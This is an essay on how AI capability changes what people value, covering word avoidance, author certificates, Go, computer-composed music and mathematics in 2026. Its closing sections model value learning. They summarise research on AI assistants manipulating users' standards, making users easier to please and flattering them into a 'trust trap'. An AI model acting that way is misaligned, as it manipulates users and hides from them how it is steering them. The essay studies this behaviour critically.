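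People who stop using a style once machines can produce it don't necessarily think less of it. A writer may delete "delve" because she now finds it ugly, because she is tired of seeing it, or because she is afraid that a reviewer will think a chatbot wrote her paper. Only the first two would be changes in her taste.

The continued rise of "significant" is more consistent with writers fearing suspicion than with their disliking the way chatbots write. Suppose that writers used a language model on 15% of abstracts, and that "delve" appears in 2% of those but in only 0.1% of the others. An abstract containing "delve" then has a 78% chance of being machine-assisted. If "significant" appears in 35% of assisted abstracts and 30% of the others, finding it raises the chance only from 15% to 17%. A writer who wants to avoid suspicion will therefore delete "delve" and leave "significant", while one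 who dislikes chatbot prose has reason to avoid both.

This doesn't settle the matter, because a rare word is also more irritating than a common one when it turns up everywhere. We also don't know that the authors made the change. Developers may have trained later models to use "delve" less, and authors could then have kept accepting whatever the model wrote without thinking about the word.

Speech is a useful comparison because listeners can usually see that a person is talking. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), Yakura and colleagues found that people giving academic talks used "delve" and other words typical of ChatGPT more often after its release. Some speakers may have been reading from scripts that a chatbot helped write. But if others picked up the words by reading them, machines made this vocabulary more attractive, or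 at least more familiar, before people learned to associate it with machines.

A better test would ask writers to choose between two versions of a sentence, one with "delve" and one without. Some would write for a reader who had watched them work without help, and others for a stranger. If only those writing for a stranger avoided the word, they would be afraid of suspicion. If both groups avoided it, their taste would probably have changed. Researchers could also ask people to rate passages containing the word after telling them that the passages date from before 2020.

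### Certificates for human authors

Some writers now offer readers evidence that a person wrote their work. In January 2025 the Authors Guild, an American organization for professional writers, introduced a "Human Authored" certification. An author registers a book, declares that a person wrote the text, and can then display the Guild's mark. Authors may still use software to check spelling or grammar. The scheme depends largely on authors' honesty, since nobody can reliably tell from finished prose whether a person wrote it.

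The certificate shows that the Guild expects some readers to care about a book's origin, but it isn't evidence that they care more than they used to. As with handmade vases, they may have had the preference before they had a chance to show it.

The number of certified books won't measure the strength of that preference either, because suspicion alone can lead writers to certify their books. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new books are machine-written. Before any books are certified, each has a 20% chance of being machine-written. If 600 of the human-written books are then certified, 400 unmarked books remain, and the chance for each of those rises to 50%. The remaining 200 human authors now have more reason to certify their books, even if readers care no more about human authorship than before.

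Sales could show more about a certificate's effect. A publisher could sell the same book with the mark in some randomly chosen shops and without it in others, then compare sales to see how much buyers valued the information. As with the label experiments, the publisher would have to repeat the trial in later years to find out whether buyers' interest was growing.

### What players think Go is for

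Records of moves and words show what people did, but not what they thought they were doing. Lee Sedol has explained his view several times since he lost to AlphaGo. Shin and colleagues quote him as saying that AlphaGo's moves made him question human creativity and realize that he had to study Go more. He retired three years after the match. 연 (2026), in *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생... 결국 답은 나만의 생각과 실력*, reports that a major reason for his decision was that AI had changed what it meant to be a professional player.

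Lee has since described himself as someone who lost his job to AI, according to the headline of *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람...당황할 필요없다"...이세돌 교수* (연, 2026). No machine took his place in tournaments, and he could have kept entering them, but he no longer had a reason to.

Michelle Kim quoted Lee in *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (MIT Technology Review, February 2026). According to excerpts that readers posted in a forum thread, Matovic's *Article* (2026), Lee said that Go had become a "mind sport". He said he had "learned Go as an art" and that someone who copies moves from an answer key is no longer making art.

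Lee may have kept the same values and changed his opinion of Go because players changed how they prepare. He may always have thought that art requires players to find their own moves. If someone had told him in 2010 that professionals would soon study a machine's answers for hours a day, he might have said then that the game would stop being an art.

Whether Go players really copy AI is open to dispute. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* describes professionals as replicating AI's suggestions rather than developing their own style, and cites Shin Jin-seo, who matches AI's choices more than 37% of the time. *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), an article in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, puts the figure at 37.5%, compared with an average of 28.5%. At that rate, Shin, who is nicknamed "Shin-telligence" for his machine-like play, still makes a different choice from AI in five moves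 out of eight.

Professionals also copied long sequences before AI. Morse points out that anyone who wanted to play an opening called the Large Avalanche against a professional had to know all of it. He thinks top games now depend a little less on memorizing such sequences and more on understanding general principles. If Morse is right, Lee may be objecting to where the answers come from, since he can't be objecting to memorization itself. A student who learns a pattern that generations of players worked out is joining a human tradition, but nobody can explain why a person would have thought of a pattern from KataGo, even if it is better.

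Morse took up Go after AlphaGo beat Lee, so he never knew the game as Lee did. He considers seeing Go as an answer sheet the most toxic way to view it, and calls the game an exploration that two players share. In his experience, weaker players are now too sure that a move is right or wrong because of a program's evaluation. Stronger players can use the same program to test their theories without travelling to Asia to ask a master. Lee and Morse both dislike the idea of looking up answers, but Lee thinks it has changed what Go is, while Morse thinks players can avoid it.

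### Prestige after the machine

The standing of top players has changed too. According to Go Magic's *The Twilight of the Gods*, the highest professional rank in Korea, 9 dan, carried the title Ip Shin. People used to take the title as a sign that its holder could compete with a god of Go, if there were one. Most 9-dan players believed this about themselves, though they accepted that they would need a handicap.

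The belief became harder to hold in 2017, when the Chinese champion Ke Jie lost all three of his games against a stronger version of AlphaGo and wept. The Guangzhou newspaper describes his reaction as the collapse of a faith in Go. Ke still played as well as he had the week before, and better than almost anyone alive, but he had learned how much better it was possible to play.

Not everyone regrets the top players' loss of prestige. In Kim's article, one player recalls that men's moves used to seem infallible, and says that studying them with AI showed her that men make mistakes. The same programs gave women training that had been harder for them to get. Other players gained confidence and skill as the top players' authority fell.

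In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo. The sponsors gave him a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points at the start. Shin had five hours, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not think during his turns. He lost the first game and won the next two, the last by 11.5 points. *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) reported the result as a sign of hope for human intelligence.

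In 2016 people wanted to know whether a machine could beat a champion. The Guangzhou newspaper presents the 2026 match instead as a student's humble challenge to a teacher, meant to find out how well a human can do with a handicap. Morse thinks KataGo is within one stone of perfect play, so the match came as close as anyone has come to testing the old boast of 9-dan players about the god of Go. A handicap win over a machine can bring a player honour because people no longer expect him to win on even terms.

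Participation, prestige and purpose can therefore change separately. More people play chess, but fewer regard skill at it as proof of a great mind. Go professionals play better openings than their predecessors did, but nobody now thinks they are close to perfect play. Lee stopped competing and thinks Go is no longer the art he learned, but he says it became more popular.

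## What practitioners say: music, and mathematics in 2026

Practitioners can give reasons for what they do, which can help to show whether their beliefs or values have changed. Records of play show that Lee Sedol stopped competing, for example, but only Lee could say that he no longer saw Go as an art. Practitioners also notice things that outsiders miss, such as whether a correct proof explains anything. But someone who has spent thirty years learning to compose or to prove theorems has status to defend, and therefore a motive for deciding that whatever the machine does was never the important part. Their testimony is more convincing when it embarrasses them, or when they said the same thing before the machine succeeded.

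### A mazurka by nobody

In the early 1980s the composer David Cope had a commission for an opera and could not write it. He thought of building a program to help him past the block, according to UC Santa Cruz (1996), where he taught. In the Computer History Museum's *Algorithmic Music*, he explains that he wanted it to suggest music in his own style so that he could reject the suggestions and write something else. The program became Experiments in Musical Intelligence, known as EMI or Emmy, and came to imitate other composers too.

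EMI chops up a composer's works and reassembles the fragments. It makes each voice flow from note to note much as in the originals, and places each fragment at a point in the new piece similar to its place in the original. Douglas Hofstadter compares this to doing a jigsaw puzzle using both the shapes of the pieces and the picture on them.

Hofstadter had already written in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that expecting a cheap, preprogrammed music box to turn out new Chopin or Bach any time soon was "a grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit". In *The Surprising Prowess of an Automated Music Composer*, he recalls finding a Chopin-style mazurka by EMI in one of Cope's books in the spring of 1995 and playing it on the piano. He knew all of Chopin's fifty or sixty mazurkas well, and would easily have believed that a graduate student who loved Chopin had written this one.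 The piece seemed to express something, which shook him.

He then lectured on EMI and tested his audiences. About a third of listeners usually failed to pick out the real Bach. At the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, nearly all the composition and theory faculty heard one mazurka by Chopin and one by EMI and thought EMI's was the Chopin.

In his essay *Sounds Like Bach*, Hofstadter lists three conclusions that he fears in his gloomier moods:

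- **Chopin is a lot shallower than he had thought.** Hofstadter had always believed that such moving music could come only from a deeply feeling person. If EMI can keep producing it, Chopin might have been just a very fluent craftsman.
- **Music is a lot shallower than he had thought.** He would then have to give up all the great composers, not only one.
- **The human mind is a lot shallower than he had thought.** A few chips could bypass the brain's 100 billion neurons and produce art as powerful as any, with no experience of living, loving or dying.

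Each of these three fears is a belief about how much depth something has, not a decision to care less about depth. Losing Chopin's depth would grieve only someone who still cared about depth. Hofstadter had connected composing programs with the depth of the human spirit in 1979, long before he heard EMI, so he would probably have had the same fears if someone had played him the mazurka then. His reaction therefore passes the test for a belief update.

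Hofstadter still cared whether a person was behind the music, so that value had not changed. He regarded pieces of music as "direct soul-to-soul messages", and when Cope described an EMI composition as a completion of the sonata that Prokofiev had left unwritten at his death, Hofstadter thought the remark close to blasphemy.

Hofstadter didn't accept any of the three conclusions, and they don't follow from EMI's success alone. EMI made its mazurka by rearranging material from Chopin's, so the feeling in it may be Chopin's. Hofstadter also wondered whether EMI had captured only the shallow features of a style, though he admitted that he couldn't clearly tell those from the deep ones. He had known about EMI for most of a year when he ranked music above chess in February 1996.

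He probably wasn't defending his status when he said this. He could have called EMI trivial, but he said that would have been cowardly and dishonest, and he instead drew attention to a bad forecast in his most famous book. His reaction may be unusual, though, because hardly anyone at his lectures seemed threatened, which surprised him. Kala Pierson, a student who was fooled at Eastman, described the mood there as "delighted horror" and enjoyed seeing the experts lose their complacency. The composer Jonathan Berger, quoted in Metanexus' *Is Music Dead?*, held that creativity is "in the ear of the beholder". Someone who agrees can hear EMI's mazurka without changing their opinion of Chopin, because they already think the listener supplies the meaning. People drew different conclusions from the same evidence because they started with different ideas of what music is.

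### The autumn of 2026

Mathematicians faced a similar but much larger shock. By mid-September OpenAI had solved the Millennium Prize version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. On 6 October it released 372 results at once, in hundreds of AI-written manuscripts (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that the proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of another central conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, within hours of each other, a day the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote about in a post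 titled *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

One of the October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She could not read the AI's paper without help from another AI, which had to combine claims from throughout the paper to explain what one key component did. She called the proof's central construction "alien craziness" but thought there might be a proof based on a more natural idea.

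Moshkovitz had an obvious reason to dislike the paper, but her complaints are specific enough for other experts to check. She now had the answer and could no longer be first to find it, so her interest in a more natural proof suggests that she wanted more than either of those things.

### Five papers and a video

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is one of the two leading conferences in theoretical computer science, where most papers consist of theorems and proofs. It changed its rules for its 2027 meeting. The *Call for Papers* limits each author to five submissions, requires authors to be human and named, and makes every submission public. Authors may use language models but must disclose any substantial use. They must also record a 20-to-30-minute video explaining the work. According to the *Author Video Instructions*, an author must appear in the video and give the talk personally,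 and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

The committee's reasons are mostly practical. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, it observes that AI lets people make progress on important problems without understanding the problem, the area or why anyone cares. Such authors would give talks and be unable to answer basic questions. The committee also feared receiving too many submissions. It expected 1,200 to 1,600, up from about 800 at each of the previous two meetings. Even with the limit on authors, STOC lists 1,665 submissions.

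Hiring may change in the same direction. A group of theory faculty has asked departments to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, plus any number of earlier ones, and to test more thoroughly how well the candidate understands them, for example with a blackboard talk. Fortnow (2026) quotes the statement in *How Will We Judge?* and recommends its guidelines, but points out that the problem is older than AI. Departments had long counted papers, so researchers wrote more of them, each just good enough for a conference to accept. When Fortnow chaired a department, he asked candidates to submit a single paper, and he was not sure that anyone always read it. He ends by asking why it took AI to make the field put quality first.

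One answer is that departments cared about understanding all along but used papers to detect it. Let $U$ be a candidate's understanding and $T$ the strength of the candidate's theorems, each in standard deviations from the average. If the two have correlation $\rho$ and a roughly linear relationship, a committee that sees only the theorems should expect

$$E[U \mid T] = \rho T$$

Suppose the correlation between theorems and understanding was 0.8 when people had to find their own proofs. A candidate whose theorems were two standard deviations above average would then have an expected understanding 1.6 standard deviations above average. If AI cuts the correlation to 0.2, that figure falls to 0.4. The committee would then want blackboard talks because theorems had become a weaker signal of understanding, even though it cared about the same thing as before.

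The July 2026 cutoff fits this explanation, because the limit doesn't apply to older papers, which are still good evidence. A committee that valued theorems for their own sake would have less reason to change its rules, since a theorem found by AI is still a theorem. But the new rules don't show that committees value understanding for its own sake. They might want it as evidence of talent, or because a conference works badly when speakers can't answer questions. STOC's policy document still describes the paper, not the video, as the main thing being evaluated.

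The substitutes for papers may also fail. Fortnow expects authors to word their AI disclosures carefully, perhaps misleadingly, once committees judge people by them. He adds that AI now seems to write many recommendation letters.

### Braverman's case for moving the goalposts

On 4 December 2026 the Princeton theorist Mark Braverman defended such changes as something more than administration. Braverman's essay, *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, contains an argument that runs roughly as follows:

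1. While proofs were hard to find, they brought direction and significance with them. A lemma mattered if it helped to reach a well-known goal or got past a notorious obstacle.
2. Machines can now produce valid proofs at scale, so finding a proof no longer settles what is worth working on.
3. Mathematics itself can't settle it either. All true theorems are equally true, and most have no direct practical use, so their significance comes from the value that people assign to them.
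4. The mathematical community therefore has to decide openly what counts as good research.
5. When it revises what it rewards because proofs have become cheap, it is doing its job and is not being hypocritical.

The mathematician David Bessis, known for solving the $K(\pi,1)$ conjecture, gives an example of how proofs used to carry significance. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, he calls the David who solved it "a social parasite" of a much better mathematician, the David who had come up with two of the definitions. The theorem brought recognition for ideas that few people would otherwise have noticed. Braverman concedes that the link was never perfect and that somebody always had to choose the goals. If so, mathematicians were assigning value long before 2026, and easily produced proofs have only made this harder for them to overlook.

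The argument is weakest where it moves from people in general to mathematicians in particular. Students, engineers and taxpayers could also reasonably want a say in what mathematics is for. Braverman's best reply is that people learn to tell deep questions from dull ones by doing mathematics for years. That is a good reason to let mathematicians choose among questions, but not much of a reason to let them decide how many mathematicians a country should employ.

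The doctoral student Amit Harlev urges committees to name the activities that will stay valuable as AI improves and to reward those (Harlev (2026), *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*). This is sensible advice coming from someone about to look for a job, but a field that always valued whatever machines did badly would have to change its values with every new model. Braverman avoids this problem by insisting that mathematicians are not in a race with AI. He accepts that a machine might propose better questions than they do, but says it cannot decide what matters to them.

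Braverman's argument covers both belief updates and value changes without separating them. A department that stops counting theorems because they no longer indicate understanding has updated a belief. But he also wants mathematicians to ask what they *will* to happen, and to choose among insight, sport, joy, education and applications. If they simply chose to care more about joy than they used to, they would be deliberately changing their values.

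### Gold after alchemy

Braverman argues that revising values need not be hypocritical, and gives the example of somebody discovering how to make gold. Its price would collapse the same day, and no one would accuse the appraisers of changing the rules.

This is a good account of price, which can change completely while a thing's final value stays the same. Gold is expensive partly because it is scarce, so an appraiser who ignored a new and unlimited supply would be incompetent. A university that hired people to produce proofs would likewise be foolish to pay as much for them after October 2026 as before. But people who love the colour of a gold ring would find it just as beautiful after the alchemist's discovery. If a mathematician loved a proof because it showed her why there are infinitely many primes, a million new proofs of other theorems give her no reason to love it less.

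A story by the poet Rumi makes the difference clearer. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, quotes a colleague, Mohammad Ghomi, recalling it. A poor man finds a puddle of rainwater in the desert, thinks it precious and carries a jug of it to the caliph in Baghdad. The caliph fills the jug with gold coins and has the man shown the Tigris on his way home. In some versions the man throws the jug into the river. He still cared about water as much as before, and his would quench thirst as well as it did in the desert, but he had learned that it had lost its worth as a gift.

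Proofs are also less interchangeable than ounces of pure gold, because one correct proof of a theorem may explain why it is true while another does not. The proof that Moshkovitz hoped for could therefore still be worth finding. Good explanations might even become more sought after if machines produce results faster than anyone can explain them.

Moreover, appraisers report a price that buyers and sellers have set, whereas Braverman wants mathematicians to set the value themselves. We would be suspicious of an appraiser who owned a silver mine and said that gold had never mattered. So the comparison shows that valuing proofs less can be honest, but it doesn't support mathematicians' authority to choose what replaces them.

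Braverman seems to want more than the comparison offers. He separates the value of a proof from the value of the human effort behind it, and holds that value lies in human engagement, whether people do mathematics for insight, for sport or for the joy of the craft. The price of gold does not depend on whether the miner enjoyed digging, so the comparison leaves this engagement out. Gutiérrez (2026), in *A critique of the mathematical economy*, also finds the analogy between theorems and currency limited, and uses the labour theory of value to explain how mathematicians earn prestige. That theory counts human work, but it usually measures a product by the labour normally needed to make it. If machines could produce proofs with little labour, proofs that took a person years would be worth less, which is the result Braverman wanted to avoid.

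### Steering, and an unfinished list

In *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, the mathematician Po-Shen Loh (2026) gives a different reason for keeping human mathematicians. He starts from the axiom that "We (humans) should help humanity flourish," and accepts that without it, humans are optional. He argues that no species has ever handed control to a less capable one, so people cannot count on regaining control once they give it to AI. They therefore need human experts wherever AI systems could do harm, from banking to drinking water. Even if AI becomes better at all of mathematics, he argues, people committed to humanity should steer the research, which requires a community of mathematicians.

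Loh was responding to critics of the open letters that thousands of mathematicians had signed. He quotes the economist Joshua Gans, who saw in the protests "a loss of control from incumbents in a scientific field". Loh answers that a profession earns the right to remain by serving everyone and being willing to change. This is a better defence than an appeal to tradition, because outsiders can ask whether mathematicians make AI safer. But the conflict of interest remains, since Loh concludes that there will be more skilled jobs than people to fill them.

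The value he defends is also mainly instrumental. If somebody found an easier way to keep AI under control, his argument for having many mathematicians would no longer hold, while someone who values the joy of the craft would still want them. Braverman gives both kinds of reason, and he too thinks a society needs many mathematically trained people to stay in charge of its machines.

In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher and mathematician at DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University, contrasts two models of mathematical progress. In the checklist model, mathematics advances when people solve major problems from a list. Such lists are fairly recent in the history of mathematics. In the generative encounter model, progress is open-ended, and what it consists of depends partly on human purposes, desires and experience.

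The difference matters to someone like Kirwin Hampshire, a doctoral student she quotes as suffering "a profound spiritual crisis". On the checklist model, he has reason to despair, because machines are working through the list faster than he could. On the generative model, a solved problem mainly gives people something new to think about. He could feel better by changing his view of what mathematics is, without changing what he cares about. But the generative model doesn't guarantee him a role in mathematics. The computer scientist Amit Sahai reports that the systems he works with already produce "beautiful new ideas" as well as proofs (Sahai (2026), *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*). If machines also come up with the next questions, people would still have to care about the answers, but they might not be the ones making progress.

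### Was understanding always the goal?

Many mathematicians deny that their values have changed. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, writes that answers are useful but were never the main value of academic mathematics, which is about understanding. He adds that people who lack understanding can't work out which answers they need. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, writes that the product of mathematical work is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs are its residue. A declaration quoted by Goedecke (2026) in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise* describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for insight. Nearly five thousand mathematicians, including 25 Fields Medal winners, had signed the declaration by 13 September.

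They may be right, or they may be falling back on what machines haven't mastered. The identity account would predict the same statements, since a machine by definition can't have *human* understanding. András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician who admits he fears for his own job, complains that many recent statements confuse such fears with the aim of research (Proofs and Prompts, *AI and Mathematics*, 2026). He wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but he doesn't want to keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working.

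What mathematicians said and did before 2026 can help decide between these explanations, and Sussman (2026), in *Only Anatevka*, points to evidence on both sides. In a 1994 essay, the geometer William Thurston argued that the purpose of mathematics is understanding, so mathematicians did not invent the idea in 2026 as an excuse. But Thurston also urged mathematicians to put far more effort into communicating ideas, which suggests that they weren't already doing so. G. H. Hardy had dismissed exposition as work for "second-rate minds". Sussman also argues that the committees awarding jobs and prizes mainly rewarded new theorems in prestigious journals, rather than teaching or simplifying and explaining proofs.

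Mathematicians rewarded papers partly as a stand-in for understanding, as Sussman accepts, so the rewards do not prove that nobody cared about understanding. Work that offered either understanding or a new result, but not both, would be better evidence. A clearer proof of a known theorem, for example, adds understanding but no new result. Researchers could count how many such proofs leading journals published between, say, 1980 and 2015, and check whether this work led to jobs and prizes. They could also read old referee reports to see whether referees ever recommended rejecting a correct and difficult theorem because its proof explained nothing. If such publications, career rewards and rejections were rare, the profession admired understanding as an ideal but seldom rewarded it.

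Even mathematicians' older statements may have been made after computers seemed a threat. Harris (2021), in *Should human beings be permitted to practice mathematics unaccompanied?*, quotes Reuben Hersh's recollection that Paul Cohen enraged him around 1976 by predicting that computers would replace mathematicians. *Epistemic Value of Proof* argues that a formally correct proof can have no value for knowledge, but it also discusses the implications for automated theorem provers. Arguments over the four-colour theorem, which two mathematicians proved in 1976 with a long computer calculation, are probably better evidence. That computer did not threaten anyone's job, so mathematicians who complained then that the proof did not explain the theorem had less of a personal stake.

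A slide at a large mathematics meeting in Seattle in January 2025 included the warnings that "proofs are amenable to chess techniques" and that "our days are numbered". In his account of the meeting, *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), Fortnow looked forward to software that would check proofs and leave referees more time to decide whether a theorem deserved publication. So nearly two years before Braverman called judging significance a core responsibility, Fortnow had seen that it would become a larger part of the work.

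Some of the testimony from 2026 counts against the view that the goal was always clear. Canonne (2026), in *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room*, tells senior theorists that they must work out what their values are and "do it yesterday". His candidates include creating knowledge, spreading it, training students and solving problems for industry. If the field had always agreed that its goal was understanding, it would not need to work this out. The organizers of FOCS, the other leading theory conference, are now asking members which of its traditional goals should remain priorities (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, 2026, *FOCS community survey*). They have no earlier answers to compare with the new ones, and they warn people not to expect anonymity. But they ask whether each person is a student, a postdoc or a faculty member, so they could check whether those with the least secure jobs answer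 differently.

The choices tenured mathematicians make next may be better evidence of what they value than anything they say. An open letter in September complained that AI results might force people to "abruptly abort" their own projects on the same problems, whatever insights their approaches might bring. Sussman asks who would be forcing them. Two of the three researchers he uses as examples have tenure and can work on what they like. If mathematicians in that position drop their projects once a machine has published a proof, being first probably mattered to them more than they admitted. Continuing when they can no longer be first would make it much easier to believe that they wanted to understand.

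## What a value-learning system gets wrong when values move

A mathematician may work on a problem because she wants to be the first to solve it or because she wants to understand it. Either motive would keep her working until a machine solved it, so if she then dropped the problem, a system that had learned her preferences from her behaviour a year earlier could not have predicted her decision. Any system that learns values from behaviour has the same difficulty when people value a skill partly because machines lack it.

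### One rating, two explanations

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose a composer rates the worth of composing out of ten, and her rating is

$$R = F + S(1 - c)$$

Here $F$ is the final value she finds in composing, $S$ is the signal and scarcity value it would have if machines could not compose, and $c$ is machines' ability to compose, from 0 to 1. If $F = 3$, $S = 5$ and $c = 0.1$, her rating is 7.5. A composer with $F = 7.5$ and $S = 0$, who cares only about composing itself, would give the same rating. Once machines improve to $c = 0.9$, her rating falls to 3.5, while the other composer's stays at 7.5.

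Collecting more ratings while $c$ stays at 0.1 doesn't help, because every combination of $F$ and $S$ for which $F + 0.9S = 7.5$ fits them equally well. A million ratings would give a very precise total but wouldn't show how much of it comes from $F$ and how much from $S$.

Statisticians call this an identification problem. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) sets out conditions under which a reward model can predict people's judgments of answers that nobody has yet scored. One is that the data must include every combination of the features that influence those judgments. If two features always occur together, nobody can separate their effects. Data from before machines could compose well fail this condition because they contain no ratings by people surrounded by good machine music.

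Another condition is that people who judge one kind of answer don't differ in hidden ways from people who judge another. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialized questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers. A developer might have the same problem when comparing people who use AI music tools with people who don't to learn how much $c$ matters. People who never cared much about composing may be the first to adopt the tools, and their low ratings would then be mistaken for an effect of $c$.

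Mistakes about $F$ and $S$ matter because systems act on their predictions. Suppose the composer can spend a free afternoon composing or taking a walk, and she rates the walk at 5. Under the formula that reward models commonly use, she would choose to compose about 92% of the time if composing is worth 7.5 to her, but only 18% of the time if it is worth 3.5. A system that attributed her whole rating to $F$ would still predict 92% when the value had fallen to 3.5, and might keep booking her composition lessons.

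In this example, the composer's circumstances change but her values don't. Yet someone who began with $F = 7.5$ and $S = 0$, and then lost most of her love of composing, would also go from 7.5 to 3.5. A system that detected only the fall could not distinguish a change in values from a change in circumstances. The difference affects what the system should do next, since a composer who prizes rare skills might like help finding another.

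Many researchers leave such changes out. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. They judged that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values and that 53% treated values as static. The 53% is a rough figure, because the annotators agreed on that question just 51% of the time and their definition of "static" included papers that left changes in values unexplained.

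### When serving a preference removes its basis

Machine ability rises because developers release more capable systems. Suppose a developer learns from ratings collected at $c = 0.1$ that people love good new music, and builds a program that writes it on request. The program gives users what they ask for, but its release raises $c$ to 0.9, and the composer's rating of her own skill falls from 7.5 to 3.5. The developer may have understood every request correctly and still caused this loss, which no one requested.

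Composers might not be able to prevent this by choosing carefully. Suppose 1,000 of them would each gain one point of convenience from using the program, and each one's use helps the developer improve it enough to raise $c$ by 0.0008. A composer who starts using it loses only 0.004 points of her own signal and scarcity value ($5 \times 0.0008$), so using it seems worthwhile. But if all 1,000 use it, $c$ rises by 0.8, and each composer gains one point but loses four. An assistant could therefore give each composer advice that is right if only her own choice is considered, and still leave them all worse off.

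A manipulative system instead changes the person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) describes such cases mathematically. The usual model of a decision-making system has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function that scores the results. The paper replaces that reward function with a family, $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the person's current standards, and lets the system's actions change $\theta$. The same event can then be good by her earlier standards and bad by her later ones. The paper shows that existing alignment techniques may give a system an incentive to influence people in questionable ways. For example, a system rewarded for satisfying its users might earn more reward by making them easier to please.

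$F$ and $S$ belong to $\theta$, while $c$ belongs to the state of the world. A chatbot that talked the composer out of loving her work would change $\theta$, whereas a program that composes well changes $c$ and can leave $\theta$ unchanged. A system using the true formula could therefore predict her loss without any theory of changing values, and its developer could decide whether the music was worth that loss. A system whose model omitted $c$ would detect only that her ratings had dropped, and might wrongly record a change in her standards.

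Manipulation can be unintentional. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that a system can reshape people's goals even if it is truthful, coerces nobody and does what people intend. In their simulations, AI systems drastically changed human values even when their influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. They propose hard limits on how far a system may influence values. Such limits, like a rule against manipulation, would not help a composer who has only heard that the program exists.

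Her case could still help researchers tell the two processes apart. If ratings fall as much among people who have never used the program as among its users, talking with it is probably not the main cause.

### How an assistant can hold its user back

A system that keeps learning would avoid relying on last year's ratings, but it can create a new problem if it also influences the person it learns from. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) studies this with a model of three quantities: a user's values $V$, her assistant's model of those values $M$, and the environment $E$, the values that would serve her best under current conditions. In the full model each is a point in a many-dimensional space, but one dimension is enough to explain how it works.

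At each step, the assistant moves its model a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the user's current values:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t + \lambda(V_t - M_t)$$

The user's values change for four reasons. They fluctuate at random, move towards those of her neighbours, move towards the assistant's model of her, and move towards $E$ as she learns from experience. Without the randomness and the neighbours, the rule is

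$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha(M_t - V_t) + w(E_t - V_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the assistant's pull and $w$ is how quickly the user adapts to her surroundings. The assistant pulls her back because its model of her is partly out of date, so its suggestions suit the person she used to be.

Now let $E$ move at a steady speed $v$. After a while, $V$ and $M$ move at the same speed, each a fixed distance behind. Since $M$ moves by $\lambda(V - M)$ at each step, and this must equal $v$,

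$$V - M = \frac{v}{\lambda}$$

The user must also move by $v$ at each step, so $v = w(E - V) - \alpha(V - M)$. Replacing $V - M$ with $v/\lambda$ gives

$$E - V = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

If $v = 0.01$ and $w = 0.1$, a user whose assistant does not influence her ($\alpha = 0$) stays 0.1 behind the environment. With $\lambda = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, she stays 0.3 behind it, and the assistant's model stays 0.2 behind her.

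The assistant's distance from its user does not depend on $\alpha$. A developer who checked only how well the assistant predicted its user would find the same gap of 0.2 whether or not it influenced her, and would miss that this influence had tripled the user's lag. Faster learning would largely solve this problem, reducing her lag to 0.12 with $\lambda = 0.5$.

Tomašev and colleagues call $\alpha$ "alignment strength" and prove that total error always rises with $\alpha$ when the environment drifts steadily. They acknowledge that the name is unusual and that $\alpha$ can be seen as a kind of influence. An assistant could do everything its user wanted and still have an $\alpha$ near zero. The proof is therefore a reason to limit how much assistants steer people, but it has little bearing on how faithfully assistants should carry out instructions.

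### Delay and lock-in

The paper also reports simulations of 1,000 pairs of users and assistants in a 60-dimensional space. As $\alpha$ rose, users fell further behind a drifting environment and their utility declined. To represent a sudden upheaval, the researchers moved $E$ by 0.8 units at once and counted the steps until average utility returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer when $\alpha$ was larger, and much longer when $\alpha$ was above 0.25 and $\lambda$ was below 0.1.

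After a bigger shock of 1.5 units, users with $\alpha = 0.1$ recovered quickly, while those with $\alpha = 0.5$ stayed far from $E$ and kept using their assistants heavily. In the model, how much people use an assistant depends on how closely $M$ matches $V$, so a user whose assistant shares her outdated values has no reason to stop. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Flattery makes it worse, because a user can't correct a mismatch that the assistant hides from her.

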